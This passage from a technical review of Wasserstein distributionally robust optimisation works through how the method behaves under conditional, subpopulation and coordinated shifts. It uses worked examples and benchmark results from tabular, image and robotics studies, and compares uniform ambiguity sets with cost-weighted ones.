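In the simulation by Liu, Shen and colleagues, the outcome is $Y=5S+S^2$ plus noise, where $S$ is a stable feature. An unstable feature is $V=\alpha Y$ plus noise. The training data had 180 points with $\alpha=1$ and 20 with $\alpha=-0.1$, and the test environments had values of $\alpha$ from −2 to 2. Ordinary linear regression put a large coefficient on $V$ and predicted poorly when $\alpha$ changed. With a transport budget of 20, the errors of Wasserstein DRO varied less across environments but were much higher. As the budget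 grew, the coefficients of both features shrank, as expected from a norm penalty.

Their other experiments used more features and chose the budget on validation data. In the first pair of rows below, they selected records so that an unstable feature tracked the outcome in most of the training data, more closely at strength 2.0 than at 1.5. In the second pair, the outcome generated the unstable features, and these features correlated with it less strongly in the test environments. The last row is a digit-recognition task in which colour predicted the label in training and the opposite label in testing.

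| Experiment | Ordinary training | Wasserstein DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Selected records, strength 1.5: mean error | 0.484 | 0.482 |
| Selected records, strength 2.0: mean error | 0.572 | 0.532 |
| Five stable and five unstable features: error, mildest to strongest test shift | 0.461 to 0.824 | 0.599 to 1.165 |
| Nine stable features and one unstable: error, mildest to strongest test shift | 0.362 to 0.580 | 0.396 to 0.596 |
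| Coloured digits: accuracy | 8.5% | 48% |

These results support a weaker criticism of Wasserstein DRO than the toy example does. Wasserstein DRO did slightly better than ordinary training on the selected records, and worse when the outcome generated the unstable features. On the digits, as in the two-feature example, the robust model avoided being systematically wrong but did no better than guessing. The comparison was also a little unfair to the robust method, because the smallest available budget was 1 and validation could not choose a ball small enough to approximate ordinary training where that worked better.

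### Conditional shift from an unrecorded variable

Conditional shift often comes from a variable missing from the data, whereas the unstable feature in these examples was recorded. Suppose a group of graduates with identical records makes up 20% of the population. Those who speak the local business language have a 60% chance of a high income, and the others have a 30% chance. If 95% of the group speak the language in the source and 20% in the target, the group's share of high earners falls from 58.5% to 36%, and the best prediction changes from high income to low income.

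If nothing else changes, 4.5% of the whole population must change label, so the order-1 distance is only $0.045\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the label cost. If $\kappa$ is infinite, no ball contains this shift. If $\kappa$ is finite, a small ball contains it but need not improve the choice of classifier. For example, if flipping a label is the way to cause an error with the lowest transport cost, every flip has the same transport cost and adds the same amount to the error rate. The worst-case error is then the training error plus $r/\kappa$ for every classifier, up to 100%. The table gives the errors within the graduate group as shares of the whole population.

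| Prediction for the graduates | Source error | Source error plus 4.5 points | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 8.3% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Low income | 11.7% | 16.2% | 7.2% |

If two classifiers differ only in their predictions for the graduates, the robust method picks the one that predicts high incomes for them, as ordinary training does. The ball contains the real shift, but it also contains the opposite shift, in which more graduates become high earners, and that is the worst case for the classifier that predicts low incomes for them.

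*When Shift Happens* by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) describes how a hidden variable that affects both inputs and outcomes can change $p(x)$, $p(y)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ at once. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards, which is Simpson's paradox. A norm penalty on that single slope can shrink it to zero but never make it positive, so a larger radius cannot recover the true relation. Reddy and colleagues find that adding features informative about the hidden variable helps, much as adding English proficiency did for the Puerto Rican income model.

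### Changes in the size of distant groups

For subpopulation shift, the difficulty is the distance between groups. In the earlier example, changing the proportions of two groups 10 units apart from 90/10 to 50/50 required an order-1 radius of 4. Suppose each group contains high and low earners, and every record the classifier labels correctly lies 1 unit from the decision boundary. A radius of 1 is then enough for the adversary to cause every record to be misclassified. A ball of radius 4, which is needed to cover the new proportions, therefore gives no useful guarantee for this classifier.

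Sets that only re-weight the training records seem the natural alternative. One version minimises conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of the training data with the highest losses. *DORO* (2021) presents such methods as a way to handle subpopulation shift when nobody has recorded the groups. If every group makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the conditional value-at-risk.

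Suppose two classifiers face the same change in proportions, which multiplies the weight of each minority record by five. Setting $\alpha$ to 20% is just enough to allow this change.

| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Training error | Worst 20% of the data | Error at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 52% | 7% | 35% | 27% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The adversary can pick out misclassified records from both groups rather than enlarge the minority as a whole, so the worst-case error is five times the training error. A scores better on the robust criterion, although B is much better at the proportions the modeller had in mind.

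Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for f-divergence balls in general. Under the 0/1 loss, each record is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so an adversary who re-weights records can raise the error only by increasing the total weight of the misclassified ones. A classifier with a lower training error therefore has a lower worst-case error, provided its worst-case error is below 100%. In that range, robust and ordinary training have the same optimal classifiers.

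In practice, training replaces the 0/1 loss with a smooth one such as logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that the robust solution is then also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises bad mistakes more heavily. (For neural networks, "solution" here means a stationary point.) The steeper loss may produce a different classifier, but it mainly makes training more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, the same loss usually applies in training and testing, so robustness measured in that loss can carry over to testing.

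This result does not carry over directly to Wasserstein balls, where an error's cost to the adversary depends on how far a record is from the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that for a small enough order-1 radius and fixed labels, the worst-case error is

$$\text{training error}+\frac{r}{\eta},$$

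where $\eta$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified record. Suppose two classifiers make no errors on 100 training records, and their nearest records are 0.1 and 0.5 from the boundary. At a radius of 0.001, their worst-case errors are 1% and 0.2%. An f-divergence ball would give both a worst-case error of zero. Wasserstein DRO at small radii thus picks the classifier with the widest gap around its boundary, among those with the fewest training errors.

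However, a wide gap is not evidence of stability. In the two-feature example, the training records lie 3.16 units from the boundary of the model that uses both features and only 1 unit from the boundary of the stable one, so choosing the model with the wider gap also selects the wrong one. And if flipping labels uses the least of the adversary's budget, as in the graduate example, distance no longer matters and the robust method again gives the same result as ordinary training.

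### Changes that move every input together

A uniform ball works well against a small common offset. For the recalibrated sensor, a radius of 0.1 is enough, and a ball of that size adds little conservatism. For some questions, the ball is no more conservative than protection against the offset requires. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that, over an order-1 ball, the largest possible rise or fall in the average of an unbounded continuous outcome equals the radius. Shifting every outcome by the radius produces this change, so the common offset is itself a worst case.

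For a classifier, the penalty is somewhat larger than a sensor offset requires. An offset that moves positive records towards the boundary moves negative ones away from it, whereas the adversary can move both towards it. With balanced classes, hinge loss, a weight norm of 2 and a sensor offset of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, while the offset can raise the loss by at most 0.1. A penalty twice as large as necessary is tolerable when the amounts are this small.

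A uniform ball big enough to include a large coordinated change may give a useless guarantee. Suppose all positive records lie at $(10,0)$ and all negative ones at $(-10,0)$, and a remounted camera rotates every input about the origin. A classifier that checks the sign of the first coordinate makes no errors until the rotation reaches 90 degrees.

| Rotation | Distance from the source | Real error | Worst error in an order-1 ball of that radius |
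|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.87 | 0% | 9% |
| 30° | 5.2 | 0% | 52% |
| 60° | 10 | 0% | 100% |

At a radius of 10, the adversary can move both classes to the origin, so no classifier can guarantee better than chance accuracy. A modeller who considered only rotations of up to 60 degrees could guarantee perfect accuracy.

### Does the fault lie with the cost and the radius?

Tuning the radius alone cannot prevent all of these failures, because no radius produces a working classifier in the two-feature example under any of the usual distances. Defenders of the method can still reply that the ambiguity sets were badly chosen in other ways, since Kuhn and colleagues express hope of good performance only for "carefully calibrated" sets.

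It works much better for the ground cost. Assigning a high cost to moving the stable feature fixes the two-feature example. The graduate example needs an asymmetric cost that allows graduates' labels to change only from high to low. The adversary then cannot increase the 11.7% error from predicting low incomes, but it can still raise the error from predicting high incomes to 12.8%. The robust method therefore predicts low incomes, which suits the target.

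Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, apply the same idea to images. A change of colour balance can alter every pixel and so produce a huge pixel distance, so they define the distance between two images as the size of the smallest colour adjustment that turns one into the other, or infinity if none does. Their classifier applies a random colour adjustment to each image before classifying it. If this noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift that adjusts images by $0.1\sigma$ on average can lower the randomised model's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. For an average shift of $\sigma$, the limit is 38 points. The guarantee needs no bound on the slope of the network, but it covers only colour adjustments, because any other change falls outside every ball of finite radius.

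A ground cost can limit where each record may move, but it cannot require all the records to move together. The transport budget adds up the costs of separate moves, so a ball that contains a shift of every record also contains the distribution in which only some of the records make their move. With a cost based on rotation angle, for example, the adversary could still rotate some images clockwise and others anticlockwise. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) restricts the ball further by specifying which random perturbations the adversary may apply to each input, with the ordinary ball as the unrestricted case, but these restrictions also apply input by input.

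The modeller also has to know which transport cost is right. If the stable and unstable features in the two-feature example swapped roles, a cost chosen for the original reversal would make the model rely on the feature that changes. Data from several environments can help the modeller choose if the unstable relation already varies among them.

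## Tests on real and simulated shifts

Constructed examples show how a uniform ball can fail, but not how often it does. Experiments can help estimate how often, depending on where their shifts come from. Many researchers create the shift themselves by moving or re-weighting data in roughly the way their method is designed to handle. Such a test can show whether the method protects against that shift and how much it worsens performance when there is no shift, but not whether shifts of this form are common. Testing that requires data from different places or years, where the researchers do not control how the target differs from the source.

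### Simulated shifts

Even for a target inside the ball, theoretical bounds are too loose to show whether robust training beats ordinary training, so simulations matter. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) studies neural networks with a limit on their slope. For every target within radius $r$, it bounds how much worse the robust network does than the best smooth function for that target. The bound is the sum of an estimation error and $4r$ times the steepest slope of the loss. With ten features and a function that has roughly two bounded derivatives, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to about $n^{-1/13}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so a thousand times more data reduces it by only 41%. The other term does not shrink as $n$ grows. Squared error has no steepest slope and needs a separate analysis.

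*Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) uses a Wasserstein method to choose where to run an experiment, and reports large gains in simulation. Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes raise test scores, but can afford a trial in only a few schools. The effect varies between schools, so a trial in unusually prosperous ones gives a misleading average. The paper represents each school as a point whose coordinates are its recorded characteristics. If the effect changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between schools, the average effects in the trial and the deployment population differ by at most $L$ times the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the two groups of schools, plus a term for unrecorded characteristics. The method therefore picks the schools that minimise the largest Wasserstein distance to any population in the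 ambiguity set.

That ambiguity set is far smaller than a full ball. In the schools experiment, it contains only the populations that result from moving every school by the same amount, up to the radius, in a direction the researcher specifies. The algorithm starts with the best selection for no shift and searches a grid of possible shifts for the one that harms this selection most. It adds that shift to a list, finds the selection with the best worst case over the list, and repeats until the list contains every shift that matters.

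The data came from 75 schools in Tennessee's STAR experiment on class size. In each run, 40 randomly chosen schools were candidates for the trial. The other 35 served as the deployment population, after their characteristics were shifted towards greater disadvantage, measured mainly by the shares of pupils who received free lunches or belonged to minorities. The table gives the average error of the estimated effect, in test-score points.

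| Shift (standard deviations) | Wasserstein DRO | Best rival in that row | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 4.15 | 7.30 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 6.11 | 9.12 |

The robust method lost almost no performance when the population stayed the same. The competing method that performed best in the first row had an error of 8.97 in the last row.

But only the robust method was given the correct direction of the shift. Bouyamourn acknowledges this advantage, calls it unrealistic in practice, and asks for further simulations in which the researcher gets the direction wrong. The comparison also can't separate the effect of robust optimisation from the effect of knowing the direction. A useful control would give a competing method the same information, for example by moving all the candidate schools one or two standard deviations in the known direction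 and then picking a selection that represents the shifted schools.

Bouyamourn's other test used a study of microcredit in rural Morocco, with 81 matched pairs of villages, and asked each method to choose six pairs. The shift re-weighted the pairs towards villages with less economic potential, which turned the average effect on profits from positive to negative. Without a shift, the robust method and its best rival had nearly the same error, 82 and 84 dirhams a year. Under the stronger of two shifts, the errors were 1,660 and 3,611. Under the milder one they were 2,181 and 2,517, both larger than the 2,006-dirham gain that the original study reported, so the robust method's estimate was not useful even though it beat its rivals.

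### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

Tests on natural shifts need a way to tell what changed, since nobody designed the change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed the decomposition behind the percentages for covariate and conditional shift in the opening section. The difficulty is that $p(y\mid x)$ can be compared only at inputs that occur in both populations. They therefore introduce a shared distribution $H$ over inputs, with density

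$$h(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,p_T(x)}{p(x)+p_T(x)},$$

where $p$ and $p_T$ are the input densities of source and target. It is high where both are high and low where either is low.

Let $R(x)$ be the model's expected loss on people with features $x$ in the source, and $R_T(x)$ its expected loss on people with the same features in the target. The total change in loss is then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_H[R]-\mathbb{E}_P[R]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_H[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_H[R]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_H[R_T]\big).$$

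Only the middle bracket changes the outcomes while holding the inputs fixed, so it measures the loss from conditional shift. The outer brackets change the inputs, so they measure the loss from covariate shift.

Suppose 80% of the source population is young and 20% is old, and the target reverses these shares. The formula for $h$ then gives each group a weight of one half. The model errs on 10% of young people and 30% of old people in the source, and on 15% and 35% in the target.

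| Inputs from | Outcomes from | Error | Change | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| source | source | 14% | | |
| shared | source | 20% | +6 | covariate shift |
| shared | target | 25% | +5 | conditional shift |
| target | target | 31% | +6 | covariate shift |

Conditional shift accounts for 5 of the 17 points, or 29%.

In practice nobody knows the densities, so the analyst pools equal numbers of source and target records and trains a classifier to predict from a record's features which population it came from. The analyst then weights each source record by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target record by its estimated probability of coming from the source, so that both weighted samples represent the shared distribution. In the example, an old person's record has an 80% chance of coming from the target and a young person's has a 20% chance. Each of the few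 old people in the source therefore gets four times the weight of each young person, which gives the even split.

Each bracket suggests a different remedy. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes an employment model trained only on people aged 25 or under and deployed on the general population. The last bracket accounted for the loss because older people were new to the model, and the remedy is to collect records of them. When young people were merely over-represented in training, the first bracket accounted for a substantial part of the loss, and re-weighting the existing records may be enough. A large middle bracket suggests that a feature is missing or that new outcomes are needed from the target. In Namkoong's example, a West Virginian employment model that did not use education performed worse in Maryland.

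The percentages can understate conditional shift. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes at inputs that occur only in the target, that change counts as covariate shift, because there is no source data to compare it with. The middle bracket also measures the change in one model's loss, not the change in $p(y\mid x)$ itself. If the model's predictions become more reliable for one group and less reliable for another, the two effects can cancel and make a large conditional shift look small.

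### Natural shifts in tables of records

A model can lose accuracy on the target because the target is harder to predict, even if no better model exists. Liu and colleagues, who compared California with Puerto Rico in 2023, therefore also computed a relative regret, the percentage by which the source model's error on the target exceeds that of the best model for the target. If the source model gets 28% of target records wrong and the best possible model 20%, the relative regret is 40%. The relative regret was small on several popular benchmarks that train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest, so a robust method has little to gain on them, whatever its ambiguity set.

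Their own testbed, WhyShift, compares 22 training methods on data about income, health insurance, house moves, taxi journeys and road accidents. They ran each method with 200 configurations per source–target pair, more than 86,000 in total, and kept the one that did best on held-out source data. The table shows seven pairs that they chose to cover a wide range of conditional shift. The decomposition is for the best configuration of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The fourth column shows how much of the variation in target accuracy across all models is explained by a linear fit on source accuracy.

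| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Due to conditional shift | Explained by source accuracy | Robust methods competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% | no |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% | yes |
| Taxi journeys, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% | yes |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% | no |
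| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% | no |
| Public insurance, New York 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% | no |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 84% | yes |

The robust methods were competitive in two settings with almost pure conditional shift and in the one with pure covariate shift, so the type of shift does not predict where they help. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy fairly well in the last two rows but poorly elsewhere. This matters for tuning because a modeller without target data can use only source accuracy. When Liu and colleagues instead chose configurations using labelled Puerto Rican data, both the robust methods and the tree ensembles improved notably.

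None of the robust methods in WhyShift uses a Wasserstein ball. They re-weight training records using conditional value-at-risk, the χ² divergence, versions of these that are less sensitive to outliers, or Group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among groups the modeller has labelled. The groups were defined by sex in the census tasks and by hour of day in the traffic tasks, and neither has much to do with moving a model from one state or city to another.

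Changing the data helped more than changing the algorithm. Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the features in the income task, which cut the accuracy lost between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1. (The accuracies they plot imply slightly smaller losses, 9.6 and 1.8.) Accuracy in California rose only from 81.4% to 81.5%, so a modeller who looked only at the California data would have had almost no reason to include the feature. A larger radius could not have replaced it, because an ambiguity set over the original features adds no information about who speaks English.

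They also tested a cheaper form of data collection. They fitted one model to Californian outcomes and another to Puerto Rican ones, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and used a small decision tree to describe the people on whom the two models disagreed most. Adding 250 Puerto Rican records from this group to the training data helped more than adding 250 chosen at random. The search needs some labelled target data, so it is no use before deployment.

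### Does the ambiguity set matter?

The November 2024 version of the same study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, examines robust methods in more depth, across five tabular datasets and 60,000 configurations. Conditional shifts were again the most common. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and model class and tuning method affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. The main results pool the robust methods, so they do not show how Wasserstein sets performed on their own.

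Namkoong, a co-author, describes an analysis of this kind on 10,000 robust models. It related target accuracy to model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the distance that defines the ambiguity set, the set's radius, the share of conditional shift and the validation method. Model class mattered most, and trees performed much better than the other two. The effect of the ambiguity set differed between predicting income and predicting public health insurance.

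In WhyShift, tree ensembles were competitive on the target in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other models did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ensembles do well on the target because they fit the source better.

The finding is still a problem for Wasserstein DRO, which can be solved exactly only for some classes of model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *DRO*, the paper that introduces the dro software library, that only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist for tree ensembles and neural networks. Someone modelling tabular data may therefore have to choose between a linear model with an exact worst-case bound and an ordinary tree ensemble that has no bound but is probably more accurate on the target data.

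Another benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks from areas such as finance, education and healthcare. The methods included DRO and Group DRO, but none labelled as Wasserstein. Robustness methods could narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but with lower source accuracy. This suggests that a narrower gap can make a method look more robust than it is. For example, a method that lowers source accuracy from 85% to 80% and leaves target accuracy at 75% halves the gap without improving accuracy on either distribution.

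### Worst-case distributions and real targets

Namkoong compared the worst-case distribution for a robust model trained in California with data from the actual states, and concluded that they did not match. If they had, training against the worst case would be good preparation for real targets. The ambiguity set is not stated for that comparison, but a follow-up used a Kullback–Leibler ball. When tree ensembles were trained on the worst-case distribution from that ball, their accuracy on real targets dropped a lot.

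The way a Kullback–Leibler adversary reweights records suggests a reason. If a classifier gets 20% of records wrong, then with the 0/1 loss and a radius of about 0.1, the adversary doubles the weight of every misclassified record and cuts the weight of every correct one by a quarter, which raises the error rate to 40%. People with identical features get the same prediction, so the adversary gives more weight to those whose labels differ from it.

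| Share who defy the prediction, in the source | Same share, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 53% |

The relation between features and outcomes weakens everywhere and reverses in the last row. A new model trained on the data in that row would learn the reversed relation. The change between California and Puerto Rico, by contrast, was concentrated among graduates in a few kinds of job.

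A Wasserstein adversary can change the records themselves as well as their weights, so these results do not carry over to it. The dro library can approximate the Wasserstein worst case for a fitted linear model, which would allow a direct comparison with real states. The worst case is likely to differ from real shifts here too, at least under order 1 with no limits on the inputs, because it can involve moving a vanishing share of records very far, and no state differs from California in that way.

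### Objections to the benchmarks

Defenders of robust methods can object that tables of economic and traffic records are an unusually hard test because so many variables are missing. Liu and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to other areas, such as medicine. Robust methods might be expected to do better on images, where conditional shift is probably rarer. However, according to Namkoong's summary of work on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, larger training sets have provided robustness to natural shifts but new algorithms have not. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, ordinary training was also more accurate than every robust method on newly collected images. The missing variables explain why conditional shift is so common in the tabular benchmarks, but these image results do not show a clear advantage for Wasserstein DRO on natural shifts.

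It is also unfair to judge a worst-case method by its average accuracy, because a robust model might do slightly worse in most states and much better in the worst one, which some users would gladly accept. Namkoong's analysis therefore also covered accuracy in the worst state, and the robust methods were unreliable there too. However, on the health insurance task, Kullback–Leibler DRO improved accuracy in the worst state. Tree ensembles trained on its worst-case distribution also did better in the worst of 50 target states, but their overall accuracy on the targets dropped a lot. A benchmark can't establish whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on how much worse a failure in one state is than a general decline.

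These methods minimise the loss under the worst distribution in a set, which is not quite the same as minimising the loss in the worst of 50 states. If the worst distribution resembles none of the states, there is no reason for the minimiser to do well in the hardest one. The mismatch between worst cases and real targets is therefore more damaging than the average results, because it makes the guarantee less relevant even to a user who cares only about bad outcomes.

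The strongest argument in defence of Wasserstein DRO is that tests on natural shifts hardly isolate it. WhyShift leaves it out, the headline results of the 2024 version do not separate one ambiguity set from another, and the detailed study of worst cases used Kullback–Leibler sets. There is strong evidence that robust methods in general do not beat ordinary training on tabular data, but the case against Wasserstein sets in particular still rests mostly on the theory of structured shifts and on small experiments.

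Namkoong still considers robust optimisation useful where someone can describe the likely shift succinctly, as with fairness across demographic groups. He wants ambiguity sets to be based on observed shifts instead of mathematical convenience. His group tried this with sets that let only a few features change, the ones that had differed most between age groups. Performance varied a lot with the choice of features.

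## Ambiguity sets that encode what is known about the shift

Like the sets that Namkoong's group tried, other ambiguity sets built for an expected shift depend heavily on the modeller's choices. A more specific set sacrifices less accuracy, but it protects the model only if the information used to build it is correct.

### Charging more for the stable feature

In the two-feature example, where the stable feature equals the label $y$ and the unstable one flips from $3y$ to $-3y$, a uniform ball large enough to contain the flip left the model with zero weights. Suppose the modeller suspects that only the unstable feature will change, and sets the ground cost to

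$$10\,|\text{change in stable feature}|+|\text{change in unstable feature}|.$$

The transport cost of the real flip is still 6 per record, so a ball of radius 6 contains it. The transport cost of reversing the stable feature rises from 2 to 20 per record.

With hinge loss, order 1, fixed labels and no limits on the inputs, the penalty is again the radius times the dual norm of the weights. For this cost and non-negative weights, the worst expected loss at radius 6 is

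$$\max(0,\;1-\theta_1-3\theta_2)+6\max(\theta_1/10,\;\theta_2).$$

For any given training margin, the penalty is smallest when $\theta_1$ is ten times $\theta_2$, which makes the margin $13\theta_2$. At this ratio, each unit increase in $\theta_2$ lowers the training loss by 13 and adds 6 to the penalty, so the worst-case loss falls until the margin reaches 1. The weights are therefore 10/13 and 1/13, or about 0.77 and 0.077, and the worst-case loss is 6/13, or about 0.46. After the flip the margin is about 0.54, so the model classifies every record correctly.

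| Charge for stable feature | Charge for unstable feature | Weights | Worst-case loss at radius 6 | Loss after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.77 and 0.077 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.97 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.03 and 0.32 | 0.19 | 1.94 |

Any charge above 3 for the stable feature, including the 10 used here, gives a model that survives the flip. The flip is then a worst case, so the last two columns agree.

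Swapping the charges by mistake is much more serious. The flip then has a ground cost of 60 per record, which puts it far outside the ball, and the model gets every record wrong after it. Yet the model's worst-case loss is only 0.19, lower than with the correct charges of 10 and 1. A modeller therefore can't choose between charges by comparing worst-case losses, because each is taken over a different set of distributions. Robust satisficing has the same problem because it also measures shifts with a ground cost.

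### Estimating the charges from several environments

Stable Adversarial Learning, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, estimates the charges from training data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals or years. It assumes that some of the recorded features are stable, meaning the average outcome given their values is the same in every environment. It also assumes that the other features add no information about the average outcome once the stable ones are known.

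The ground cost is $\sum_k a_k^2(x_k-x'_k)^2$, with fixed labels. The smallest charge $a_k$ is 1 and the others can be larger. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. With the charges held fixed, perturb the training records by gradient ascent and train the model on them, as in the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues.
2. Compute the model's average loss $L_e$ in each environment $e$, and from these the score
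$$\text{average of the } L_e\;+\;\alpha\,\big(\text{largest } L_e-\text{smallest } L_e\big).$$
3. Adjust the charges in the direction that lowers the score.

Step 3 is awkward because the charges affect the score only indirectly. They change how far the records move, which changes the trained model and therefore the losses. The algorithm approximates the effect at each stage and multiplies these approximations together.

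The number α sets how much the score penalises unequal performance across environments. If α is 1, a model with losses of 0.2 and 1.0 in two environments scores 1.4, while a model with a loss of 0.7 in both scores 0.7. Each environment counts equally in the score, even if it supplied only a few records.

The method fails if the unstable feature behaves the same way in every training environment. In the two-feature example, a transport cost of 10 on either the stable or the unstable feature gives a model with no training loss. If the unstable feature equals $3y$ in every environment, both models score zero, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring the correct costs. If the unstable feature instead equals $y$ in one of two environments, then with α at 1 the model with the correct costs scores 0.23 and the other scores 0.97. The unstable correlation therefore has to vary somewhat across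 the training environments, though the training data need not contain the reversal.

Past variation can also be misleading. If a faulty instrument disturbed the stable feature in one hospital, the algorithm might treat that feature as the unstable one. And if the outcome depends on an unrecorded variable, as in the graduate example, there may be no stable set of recorded features.

Liu and colleagues prove that their weighted ball lies inside the uniform ball of the same radius. This helps explain why the method is less pessimistic, but it doesn't establish that the smaller ball still contains the target distribution.

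The experiments included invariant risk minimisation, which trains a single model to work well in every environment. It is a fairer comparison than ordinary training or uniform Wasserstein DRO, which received the pooled data without environment labels. The table covers the simulations and the coloured digits from the earlier comparison.

| Experiment | Invariant risk minimisation | Stable Adversarial Learning |
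|---|---|---|
| Selected records, strength 1.5: mean error | 0.475 | 0.450 |
| Selected records, strength 2.0: mean error | 0.477 | 0.452 |
| Five stable and five unstable features: error, mildest to strongest test shift | 0.345 to 0.504 | 0.357 to 0.458 |
| Nine stable features and one unstable: error, mildest to strongest test shift | 0.328 to 0.394 | 0.287 to 0.294 |
| Coloured digits: accuracy | 51% | 57% |

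The fourth row is the best result for the method, since the error hardly changes as the shift grows. The digit result is much weaker. Random label noise limits any classifier that ignores colour to about 80% accuracy, but 57% is still not far above guessing. In the digit experiment, the charges applied to 128 features extracted by a neural network, which are not guaranteed to separate shape from colour.

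Liu and colleagues also predicted house prices in King County, Washington, after training on houses built between 1900 and 1920. Their method had the lowest average error over houses built up to 2015, though it did worse than the other robust methods on the oldest houses. In an income task with fewer than 900 training records, it was best in almost all of the ten demographic environments. The results are encouraging, but the tests were small.

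### Known directions

Sometimes the available knowledge concerns a combination of features. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the ground cost

$$c(x,x')=\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\sum_j b_j\,\big(v_j\cdot(x-x')\big)^2,$$

where each $v_j$ is a direction obtained from outside the training sample. It could be the coefficients fitted in an earlier study, or a main pattern of variation in a large unlabelled dataset. A charge $b_j$ of zero ignores the direction, and an infinite charge forbids any move that changes $v_j\cdot x$.

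Suppose an earlier study found that the outcome depends on the sum of two features, so $v=(1,1)$. Under a uniform Euclidean cost, the coefficients $(3,3)$ and $(3,-3)$ have the same norm, 4.24, and so the same penalty. With $b=4$, the norm in the penalty falls to 1.41 for $(3,3)$ but stays at 4.24 for $(3,-3)$. The method therefore shrinks the model towards the earlier finding, whereas a uniform cost shrinks it towards zero.

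Wang and colleagues choose the charges by cross-validation on a labelled sample from the current population. A direction that doesn't help with prediction should therefore receive a low charge, but cross-validation can't detect a direction that predicts well today but changes next year. Their result for future populations assumes that the coefficients change mainly at right angles to the known directions. The radius they recommend also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which suits sampling error but not a lasting shift. They report gains in simulations and on single-cell biological data.

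### Learned spaces

Photographs and three-dimensional objects have no short list of features on which to base a distance. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, instead learn a space in which distances reflect what matters for the task. They train control policies for robots, and each data point is a whole environment, such as an object that a robot arm has to pick up.

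An encoder network turns each environment into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder network turns latent vectors back into environments. A third network predicts from the latent vector how badly the current policy will do. Ren and Majumdar limit the slope of this prediction, so an easy environment and a hard one must have latent vectors that are far apart. They then define an order-1 Wasserstein ball in the latent space, whose distributions in principle generate realistic environments that differ in difficulty.

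Each training cycle starts from existing objects, moves their latent vectors towards higher predicted cost, decodes the results into new objects and adds them to the training set. The policy then trains on the larger set, and the cycle repeats 30 times. In tests on a real robot arm with 40 common objects, three policies trained this way succeeded 95% to 97.5% of the time. Policies trained without generated objects succeeded 82.5% to 85% of the time, and those trained with random shapes or with objects from an existing grasping dataset succeeded 90% to 92.5% of the time.

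In a second task, a controller had to steer a pendulum upright using images of a backdrop from a camera mounted on the pendulum. The method earned higher rewards than training without generated backdrops when a landmark changed in size or position, and a slightly lower reward when nothing changed. Seven handwritten digits also served as backdrops, and removing the limit on the slope lowered the reward on all of them. Random changes to the latent vectors generally did worse than the adversarial search, so the learned space alone doesn't explain the gains.

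These experiments support the search procedure more than the ball, because each search stops when the predicted cost has risen by a fifth of its range rather than at a fixed radius. The theoretical bound covers the predicted cost, not the real one. The method also depends on the variety in the original data. If no training mug has a handle, the decoder is unlikely to produce a mug with one.

### Mixtures of several sources

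Data from several sources can also show how the relation between inputs and outcomes varies. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) fits a separate prediction $\hat p_k(y\mid x)$ to each source $k$ and considers mixtures

$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_k\beta_k\,\hat p_k(y\mid x),$$

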